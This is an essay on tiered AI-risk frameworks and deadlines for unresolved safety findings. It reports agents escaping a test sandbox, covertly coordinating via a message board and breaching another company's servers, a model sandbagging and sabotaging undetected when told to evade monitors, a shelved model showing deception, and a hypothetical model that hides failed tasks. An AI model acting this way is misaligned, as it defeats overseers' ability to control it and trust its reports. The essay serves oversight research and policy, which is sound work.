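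The rule should count only evidence that would probably have come out differently if the danger were real. A new laboratory trial qualifies if it was large enough to detect a dangerous level of help from the model and used a model at least as capable as the one in question. For deception, the company should explain the original behavior, remove its cause and show that the behavior no longer appears in tests the model does not recognize as tests. The new tests should be at least as hard as those that put the model in the tier. People who do not gain from the release should judge the results.

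A rival's release does not meet this standard, nor does the expense of the safeguards or a year without incidents while they are in place. The passage of time is weaker evidence of reduced risk here than it is with terrorism. A plot tied to a holiday becomes less likely once the holiday has passed, but a model keeps its abilities, and users may find better ways to draw them out. Automatically returning a model to a lower tier after 15 days would therefore be reckless. The company's written reasons for the designation could still expire, so that the company had to renew or replace them while the safeguards stayed in place.

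The task force also wanted the government to tell the public after each alert what had happened to the threat. An AI company could do the same whenever it moves a model to a lower tier, by publishing the original finding along with the evidence that overturned it.

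## Do middle tiers make decisive action less likely?

Some people expect that a company with no middle tier would stop more often, because it would have to choose between stopping and carrying on. They argue that some findings would have led to decisive action if there were no middle tier, but companies put them there because the response is milder. In their view, the findings then stay in that tier while the model does harm that a halt would have prevented.

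Most of the disagreement is about whether those halts would have happened without a middle tier. Evidence of misalignment is usually ambiguous, a halt is expensive, and a company with no middle tier can still ignore a worrying result. If the company would otherwise dismiss most of its findings, a middle tier gets them some attention, and removing it would make the company less cautious.

### How many findings have to move up

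Suppose a company reviews 100 findings (the numbers here are invented). With no middle tier, 20 findings lead it to halt work, and it dismisses the other 80. If it then adds a middle tier and moves 10 of those 20 findings and 40 of those 80 into it, only 10 findings lead to an immediate halt.

The total number of halts depends on how many of the 50 findings in the tier later move up. If 10 do, the company halts 20 times, the same as without the tier. If 15 do, it halts 25 times, and if two do, it halts only 12 times.

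The break-even point is therefore 20%, the share of findings in the tier that would otherwise have led to a halt. If only two of the 50 would have led to a halt, 4% have to move up to break even. A tier that mostly collects findings that would otherwise have been neglected can move up only a small share of them without reducing the number of halts.

But a late halt prevents less harm than a prompt one. If half the harm has happened by the time a study ends, 20 of the 50 findings must move up to offset the 10 prompt halts.

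The middle tier's safeguards may also prevent some harm, even if no finding ever moves up to a halt. Suppose all the findings are equally dangerous and the safeguards prevent a fifth of the harm. For the 10 findings that would have led to a halt, the company loses four fifths of the protection, which equals eight halts. For the 40 it would have dismissed, it gains a fifth, which also equals eight halts, so total protection is the same as without the tier. Better safeguards would increase the total, but a tier that only requires watching would lose the protection of all 10 halts and add none. The findings that would have led to a halt are probably more dangerous than the rest, so real safeguards would have to prevent more than a fifth of the harm to make up for the lost halts.

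Nobody can observe which findings would have led the same company to halt without a middle tier. Even the Columbia accident is uncertain evidence. The mild classification of the October 2002 foam loss seems to have prevented a halt, but NASA had put every earlier known loss from that part of the tank in the stricter class and kept flying. Managers had presumably accepted weak arguments that the losses were harmless, and they might have done so again.

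### What people do with a middle option

Experiments can give one group two options and another group three, a comparison that isn't possible with historical cases. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), consumer researcher Itamar Simonson found that products tended to gain buyers when they became the middle option in a set, which is called the compromise effect. The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as members of a company's safety panel usually do.

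Simonson and Amos Tversky gave the best-known example in *Choice in Context* (1992). They asked one group to choose between two Minolta cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. They offered another group a third camera as well, at about $470, and 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among people in the second group who chose one of the original two cameras, 72% chose the $240 one, compared with 50% in the first group.

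Simonson and Tversky added an extreme option, which is like adding a halt to a framework that offered only "continue" and "continue with safeguards". The halt makes safeguards look moderate, so a panel may choose them in cases where it would once have continued without them. A top tier can therefore make a company more cautious even if the company never uses that tier.

Simonson and Tversky expected a new option placed between two existing ones to take buyers from both, though not always equally. When products differed in price and quality, the middle option tended to take more buyers from the cheaper, lower-quality one. A halt is more like the expensive product, since it gives the most protection for the largest sacrifice. If companies behaved like these shoppers, they would mostly apply a middle tier to findings they would otherwise have ignored. But a shopper who pays for quality enjoys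 it, whereas much of the benefit of a halt goes to people outside the company, so a company may be more willing than a shopper to settle for the middle option.

The effect has held up reasonably well. Müller, Kroll and Vogt (2012), in *Do Real Payments Really Matter?*, found it when people had to buy what they chose. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016) combined many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Extremeness Aversion* and found that its size depends a good deal on the products and the design. We can't tell from this research how large the effect would be among experts who spend days on one decision.

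People also tend to wait for information even when it seems unlikely to change their choice. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and were offered a cheap vacation. They could buy it, decline it, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Of the students who imagined that they had passed, 54% bought the vacation, as did 57% of those who imagined that they had failed. But when the result was due in two days, only 32% bought it and 61% paid to wait. Many of them would apparently have bought it whatever the result. Ziano and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 and found the same pattern.

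This is good evidence for one part of the argument against middle tiers. A company that always has another test under way may wait for the result even when it already has enough reason to halt, as in the earlier example of a test that was right only 60% of the time.

Another experiment suggests that removing the middle tier would not solve the problem. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Simonson let some people decline to choose any product, and the compromise effect became weaker. Some people seem to pick the middle option to avoid a hard choice, and they will put the choice off if they can. A company that abolished its middle tier could also put off its decision. Its staff would keep discussing the finding while work continued, and no label would show outsiders that a decision was pending.

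### Juries with a third verdict

A criminal jury's work is closer to a safety panel's, because jurors weigh evidence about a danger and must justify their views to one another. Scottish juries long had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and "not proven". The last two had the same legal effect, acquittal, but many people took "not proven" to mean that the jury had suspicions it could not confirm.

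In *Scottish Jury Research*, a study for the Scottish Government, Rachel Ormston and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of the third verdict on 64 mock juries of 12 or 15 people. Half the juries watched a film of a rape trial and half watched a film of an assault trial. Each film lasted about an hour, and the juries then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The researchers gave half the juries all three verdicts and the other half only guilty and not guilty. They also varied the size of the jury and the majority needed for a verdict.

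Jurors who could choose "not proven" were less likely to favor a guilty verdict. Ormston and colleagues concluded that removing this option might lead more jurors to favor conviction in finely balanced trials. Jurors disagreed about what "not proven" meant, and some proposed it as a compromise when their jury was split. The study is better evidence about jurors' votes than about final verdicts, because it compared only 32 juries that had the option with 32 that did not.

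In earlier experiments, Lorraine Hope and colleagues (*A Third Verdict Option*, 2008) found that jurors who had the choice were more likely to pick "not proven" than "not guilty". One of the two studies also varied the strength of the evidence, and when it was moderately strong, the third verdict significantly reduced the conviction rate as well. The middle option thus took votes from both other verdicts, and it reduced convictions in the kind of case where a company would be most likely to use a middle tier.

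When the Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish the "not proven" verdict, it also raised the majority required for conviction from eight of 15 jurors to 10, partly to offset the extra guilty votes expected without that verdict.

The jury research is the best evidence that people take decisive action less often when they have a middle option. It does not show that AI companies lose much by having a middle tier, because a "not proven" verdict ends the case. The accused goes free without supervision, and nobody has to look for more evidence. The verdict is like a middle tier that requires nothing and never leads to a higher one. A company can instead require safeguards in its middle tier and halt later if the evidence becomes stronger. The graded-alarm experiments also suggest a benefit that the jury studies could not measure, since people responded more reliably to the top alarm level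 when there was a lower one.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In 2026, OpenAI had both slow responses and costly halts. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but it gave them access to an internal service for installing software. The agents learned to leave messages for one another on this service and to reach the internet through it. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

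In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. The leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant this was. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

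On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security incident, blocked one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. It then resumed its hacking tests. By July 8, the agents had a new message board, and on July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI began to stop the tests on July 19, after another alert.

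Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had used the message board.

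The delay plainly did harm, since the breach came two weeks after the June alert. It is less clear that having a milder option kept the staff from stopping the test. The staff on call in June considered stopping it and decided not to. If their only other choice had been to ignore the alert, they might well have ignored it.

The July decision fits the argument better. The tests had already been interrupted, so OpenAI only had to leave them off. Because it could repair the service and carry on, it restarted them before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A rule against restarting tests before explaining the agents' behavior would probably have prevented the breach.

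Neither decision involved a formal tier, though. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reviewed an earlier training run that had helped produce the research model, and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission as training went on. That was evidence of misalignment, but nobody had collected it, so nobody could have used a framework to sort it into the right tier.

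OpenAI responded to the incident by trying to define its tiers better rather than reduce their number. It promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building a monitoring system with graded responses, and eventually wants that system to shut down severe cases automatically.

### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI was still dealing with the breach when it tested Astra, its next major model. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. The next day, it announced the finding and paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

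This sequence can count against the claim that middle tiers prevent decisive action. "Cannot rule out" is a middle state, and OpenAI responded to it within a day by stopping work that it wanted to do. If its framework had applied only to a confirmed Critical rating, OpenAI could have waited another 25 days to impose those restrictions.

The other explanation is that OpenAI stopped because of Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff were already slowing down before the Astra finding. In a talk earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later said Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

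OpenAI's own posts make it possible to separate some of the measures.

| What OpenAI did | When | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | After the breach | Mainly the breach |
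| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | August 7 | The finding about Astra |
| Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, beyond training and tests | August 7 | The finding about Astra |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Both |

The breach probably prompted the measures that covered many models, while the framework probably prompted those that covered only Astra and began on August 7. By this test, the two-week pause was mostly a response to the breach. OpenAI said in September that the pause followed the incident and that it used the time to make its training systems more secure. But in August, OpenAI had presented the breach and the Astra finding as joint reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI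 training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

The breach also led to the most decisive step of the summer. OpenAI quarantined the research model that had carried out most of the attack, and Forlini reports that the company later deactivated it. No tier had required that. The case shows that a company can act decisively after visible harm whatever its framework says, but it doesn't show that a company would act beforehand.

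Even the measures that came from the Astra finding might have been weaker without the recent breach. OpenAI was already rebuilding its security and had just learned how much damage a less capable model could do. The framework gave it a reason to restrict Astra in particular, and the breach made it hard to treat that reason as a formality. Because the finding and the breach came within three weeks of each other, the Astra case cannot show how OpenAI would respond to a similar finding without a recent disaster.

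The Astra case does show that a finding need not stay in a middle tier for long. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra in 25 days, while Anthropic's doubt about biological weapons has lasted for more than a year. One reason is that hacking is easier to test. OpenAI could check whether Astra would break through a well-protected browser, which it did, while a biology trial takes months. Another is that much of OpenAI's work on Astra remained paused until the company either met the new requirements or showed that they were unnecessary, whereas Anthropic could sell its models while the question stayed open. Two cases are too few to separate these reasons, but a company could act on the second by making its middle tiers uncomfortable enough that its managers want to leave them.

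### Critical as a condition for release

The framework's instruction to halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards had little effect on Astra. OpenAI set the new requirements in August, before it had called the model Critical, and continued work that met them. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

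OpenAI also seems to have assumed throughout that it would release Astra. By August 10, it was saying that it would eventually do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That was three days after the first finding and three weeks before OpenAI finished assessing the danger. The tier affected when and how OpenAI released the model, but there is little sign that it could have prevented the release.

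OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a revision on August 18, but was still working on it two weeks later when it judged Astra, its first Critical model. It used the existing wording, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and decided what counted as sufficient.

The defense of the middle tier is that it should set a condition for release. If good safeguards can make a dangerous model safe enough to use, a permanent stop would only deprive people of its benefits, including help finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI did make substantial changes. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also accepted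 that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

This defense depends on the quality of the safeguards, and OpenAI had found a weakness in monitoring, its second line of defense if Astra misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI replied that Astra did this under instruction and was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

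That reply relies on the alignment tests, which also have limits. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from the number of warnings raised during everyday tasks. The weakness in monitoring might have justified a longer delay, but OpenAI classed it as a matter to keep investigating, so even the top tier worked like a middle one on this point.

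A tier counts as a stop only if some realistic result would keep a model from release. OpenAI did not say beforehand what result would have kept Astra from release, so its approval of the model is weak evidence about whether the tier is a stop, and a refusal would be stronger evidence.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Less than a month later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6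 Astra, especially at working without human help.

This was decisive action on evidence of misalignment, taken without pressure from a public disaster. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company with middle tiers will always assign awkward results to them. The 2025 framework did not require OpenAI to shelve a model for deception alone, because deception falls under a Research Category and cannot by itself put a model at High or Critical.

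But the case also supports part of the argument against middle tiers. Jain described a "bar" the model had failed to meet, which suggests a pass-or-fail judgment instead of a graded one. By early September, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before the company would use it internally. When a result can only be pass or fail, staff have to make a decision about it. OpenAI has not made clear how it set the bar for GPT-6.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company applied a fixed limit or judged the results as a whole.

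The Critical tier may have contributed too, because the safeguards for a model at High or Critical have to hold up against any deception that testers find. GPT-6.1 was probably as good at hacking as its predecessor, and if so, its deceptiveness was a direct problem for the safety argument. Deception that led only to more study in a weaker model could then block the release of a stronger one.

Shelving GPT-6.1 was also easier than shelving GPT-6 Astra would have been. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to offer and could expect another soon. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. Withholding GPT-6 Astra would have left OpenAI selling an older generation while its competitors moved ahead.

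GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though some results were worse, so OpenAI does not seem to have lowered its standard to release it. OpenAI could show this by publishing the scores that GPT-6.1 failed on next to those of GPT-6.2.

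## Rules that limit time in a middle tier

OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra within weeks, partly because much of its own work had to wait for the answer. When indecision doesn't hold up work, a company needs a rule that creates pressure to decide. The simplest is a deadline after which an undecided finding automatically moves up a tier. The people who want to continue then have to win the argument before the deadline, whereas without one, work goes on while the people who want a halt try to win it.

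A deadline fails if managers can keep moving it, as NASA's managers did with the report on shuttle foam. A cap on waivers limits this. Lawrence Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row. Under a cap of two, he would have needed someone else's approval for the third. Staff can still get around a cap by closing a finding and opening a similar one under a new name.

Whoever decides also needs evidence. In a study plan, written before anyone has seen the data, the company names the test, the date and the result that would make it halt. The team then can't easily explain away a bad result. The plan is useless if the test could not detect the danger, and it often needs to say what happens if the test runs late or gives an unclear answer.

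If a company publishes a list of its open findings and how long each has been open, outsiders can notice when it neglects them. But the company can make the list look better by merging findings or closing them with little justification, and publishing how long a finding has been open does not oblige anyone to act on it.

Under the last rule, someone who would lose nothing from a halt makes the assessment. Months before OpenAI's models attacked other organizations, two employees warned top executives by email that security was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. An outside assessor has no release date to meet, but may ask for a halt too readily because they lose nothing from it, or may not ask at all if they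 need the company's fees or goodwill.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

American banking law combines several of these rules. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual losses were much larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five tiers by their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The table shows the tiers as they stood in the 2008 crisis but leaves out other ratios that banks also had to meet.

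| Tier | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% of assets, weighted by risk | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, limit its growth, and get approval for acquisitions and new branches |
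| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | The regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers; senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, or justify another course |

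To put off closure, a regulator must document its reasons and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays insured depositors when a bank fails. For banks that the FDIC does not supervise, the regulator therefore needs consent from the agency that loses money if the delay goes badly. The two agencies must reconsider the delay every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the tier, the regulator must close it unless the bank is recovering and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

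The 2008 crisis was the system's first severe test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. These losses were about as large, as a share of assets, as those from failed banks that had never entered the process. This comparison leaves out banks that raised capital to escape the lower tiers and survived, so it understates the benefit. Regulators told the GAO that the system pushed banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

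The main problem was that capital is a late sign of a bank's trouble. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital, and borrowers stop paying on $12 million of the loans. If the bank will recover only half of that $12 million, its real capital is $2 million, but it can keep reporting nearly $8 million until it records the losses. By the time its reported capital falls to $2 million, it may owe more than it owns. The GAO found that earnings, loan quality and access to cash all helped to predict failure. Examiners had often seen problems in these areas well before a bank failed, but did not consistently act on them.

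A joint review by the inspectors general of three regulators, also from 2011, found that regulators had closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly but that losses were still large. Regulators had mostly met the deadline for closing these banks, but the deadline started running too late. The economists Rebel Cole and Lawrence White later estimated that earlier closures could have saved the FDIC as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of what the failures cost it.

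Silicon Valley Bank never entered the process. It was well capitalized on paper when it collapsed in March 2023, because its reported capital left out large losses on bonds it had not sold. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. These findings were confidential, and no number of them would have forced supervisors to act. In 2024 the GAO said that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating such problems were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria.

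For an AI company, the equivalent of capital would be proven harm or a confirmed dangerous ability. Attempts to evade monitoring or probe the edges of a test environment appear earlier, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. They are also less reliable signs of danger, so a deadline that starts with them will force more decisions about models that turn out to be harmless.

### Pausing after 30 minutes

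The shortest deadline of this kind is in OpenAI's rule from August 2026, under which staff should pause an activity if they can't disprove a top-priority alert about it within 30 minutes. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something suspicious, so the activity might run for about an hour after detection. A strict default works well here because a short pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

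The rule would probably have changed the outcome in June, when on-call staff reviewed a real alert about the ExploitGym agents and let the test continue. They could hardly have shown that the alert was false. But the rule applies only if the monitoring system is running and gives the alert top priority, and staff have to carry out the pause themselves.

OpenAI's September training guidelines include an automatic pause that takes effect if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Acknowledging an alert is much easier than disproving it, so an employee could acknowledge one after five minutes and then spend two days investigating. The automatic pause would never start, and only the August expectation would stop the run. OpenAI could close this gap by letting the clock run until somebody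 resolves the alert.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Reaching the internet is a good trigger because software can check for it. An automatic stop for deception would be much harder to build, because somebody usually has to interpret the model's behavior.

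### Safety cases before training continues

For slower questions, OpenAI proposes safety documentation as a checkpoint before each frontier training run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a practice that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as release, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. If a company cannot make that argument, it does not go ahead, so an unanswered question counts against continuing.

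OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By one account, somebody outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

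Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than deciding by majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a bad case, independently of one another. At least one will object 87.5% of the time, while a majority will object only half the time. Vetoes also block more good cases. If each reviewer wrongly objects 10% of the time, 27% of good cases will be vetoed. In practice the reviewers will not be independent, since they work for the same company, read the same documents and want the same models to succeed.

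Auditors and a board committee are to get access to the safety cases, which helps. Under the guidelines, the conclusions of investigations into serious misalignment will also be published, but only once each investigation ends. An investigation that never ended would produce no public report, although staff would get regular updates. A public entry giving each investigation's start date would let outsiders see which ones were still open.

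### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic's schedule calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, which ensures that the company reviews its open questions regularly. But the same finding can appear in report after report, as candidate species did in the Fish and Wildlife Service's yearly reviews. The interval is also long compared with a model's life. OpenAI went from its first doubt about Astra to a release in less than four weeks, so a company could test, release and replace a model between two reports.

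When outside review applies, its terms are good. Anthropic promises reviewers a report with few or no redactions and wants them to have no major conflicts of interest, and the reviewers are to publish a comprehensive review. But in February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots. The July version of its policy ties the category of "highly capable" models, which matters for external review, to its threshold for automated research. Evidence that a less capable model deceives people does not appear to trigger a review by itself, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one.

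In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed laws that would go further by requiring risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They should see problems sooner than someone who reads a report twice a year, but a voluntary arrangement does not necessarily let them stop anything.

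Who should employ the assessors is still an open question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's proposal for a new market of private assessors. It points out that a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. A government assessor would not depend on the companies for business, but it would need staff who can keep up with them.

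Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are not longer because research continues with the slightly weaker model already in use. A waiting period would therefore give evaluators some time while slowing progress modestly. But when it ends, the company can go ahead unless something else stops it, which is the opposite of the default under an escalation deadline.

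### Thresholds that companies share

A company that stops on schedule may lose ground to one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to waive its own deadlines. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for all frontier developers. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

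OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. A shared measure would leave each company less room to decide for itself whether it had crossed a threshold. But an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same perplexity, so the score can be used to decide when to demand evidence about a model's aims, but it can't serve as that evidence. It could also miss abilities that a model gains from later training or better tools, much as Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital left out losses on its bonds.

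The post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) describes the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair criticism of the text as it stands. The proposal does suggest one useful test for where to set the first limit: whether people can still monitor what models do, which is already harder with Astra.

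### Objections to deadlines

Deadlines can force people to decide badly. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis. Even if the analysis is right, that deadline pushed officials toward approval, whereas escalation by default pushes toward needless halts.

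Those halts can cause larger losses than letting the models continue. In the earlier example, pausing a model lost 10 units and continuing with a dangerous one lost 100. Suppose 30 findings reach their deadline unresolved. If six of the models are dangerous, escalating all 30 loses 300 units and letting them all continue loses 600, so escalating by default is the better choice. If only two are dangerous, letting all 30 continue loses 200, so escalating is the worse choice. Companies can reduce the losses from escalation by starting with a temporary suspension, which loses less than cancelling a model.

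Staff may keep findings out of the middle tier so that the time limit never starts. I think this is the strongest objection to such limits in practice, and it would be easy to miss in a company's published records.

Banks had a similar incentive to delay recording bad loans. A deadline also could not have applied to the signs of misbehavior in OpenAI's training run before the Hugging Face breach, because no one had collected them.

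Fear can also delay reports. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program. Their letter gives one side of a disputed event, but a safety case does depend on people being willing to report problems. Counting the time limit from when someone first observes a problem, rather than from when someone reports it, reduces the gain from delay. Auditors can check the date of the first observation if the company keeps unalterable records, as OpenAI's September guidelines require.

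Companies can also meet the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. The Alignment Forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* describes how OpenAI suspended internal use of a model that had got around its sandbox, then restored limited access weeks later. OpenAI had replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. This result is real evidence, but OpenAI had published no standard for how much the monitoring had to catch. The post found that companies across the industry specify which abilities should make them act, but hardly ever what would have to be true before they resume.

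### A deception finding with a deadline

Suppose a company adopts a 60-day deadline with escalation as the default and allows one 28-day extension. In January 2027, its monitoring shows that a model claimed success on 9 of 300 coding tasks it had failed, and that the model's written reasoning described hiding the failures.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11 | An engineer sees the results, and the clock starts |
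| January 13 | The company stops the model from working unsupervised and adds the finding to its public list |
| January 22 | An outside assessor approves the study plan |
| March 12 | The 60 days end; the company requests its one extension |
| March 30 | A further test result meets the condition for a halt |
| April 9 | The extension would have ended |

The team suspects that training rewarded the model for reporting success. It plans to correct the reward, retrain the model and test it on 3,000 new tasks that look like ordinary work. If the model hides no failures, the finding moves down a tier. If it hides one, the company can use the extension to run 1,700 more tasks, and the model must hide no failures in those. If it hides a second, or the tests are unfinished when time runs out, the company withdraws the model and halts training of its successor, which uses the same reward.

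By March 12, the model has completed the 3,000 tasks and hidden one failure, and the assessor agrees to the extension. On March 30, after 4,100 tasks in total, the model hides a second failure. Product managers point out that this is a rate of about one in 2,000, below the company's limit of one in 1,000. That is the best estimate, but the true rate could still plausibly be above the limit, and the plan required more confidence that it wasn't. The company halts the same day.

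The halt may well be needless, because a model that really hides one failure in 2,000 tasks would pass this plan only 37% of the time. A model that hides one in 10,000 would pass 93% of the time, and one at the limit would pass 8% of the time. The company accepted those odds in January, before it knew which model it would have to withdraw. To resume, it has to find what the first correction missed, then correct the model again and test it from the beginning. Adding tasks to the old total until the result looked acceptable would give the model repeated chances to pass.

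If the engineer had recorded the nine cases on January 11 as a known fault in the reporting software, none of the time limits in this schedule would have started. The assessor therefore also needs to sample the raw records each month, including records of faults that staff consider harmless.
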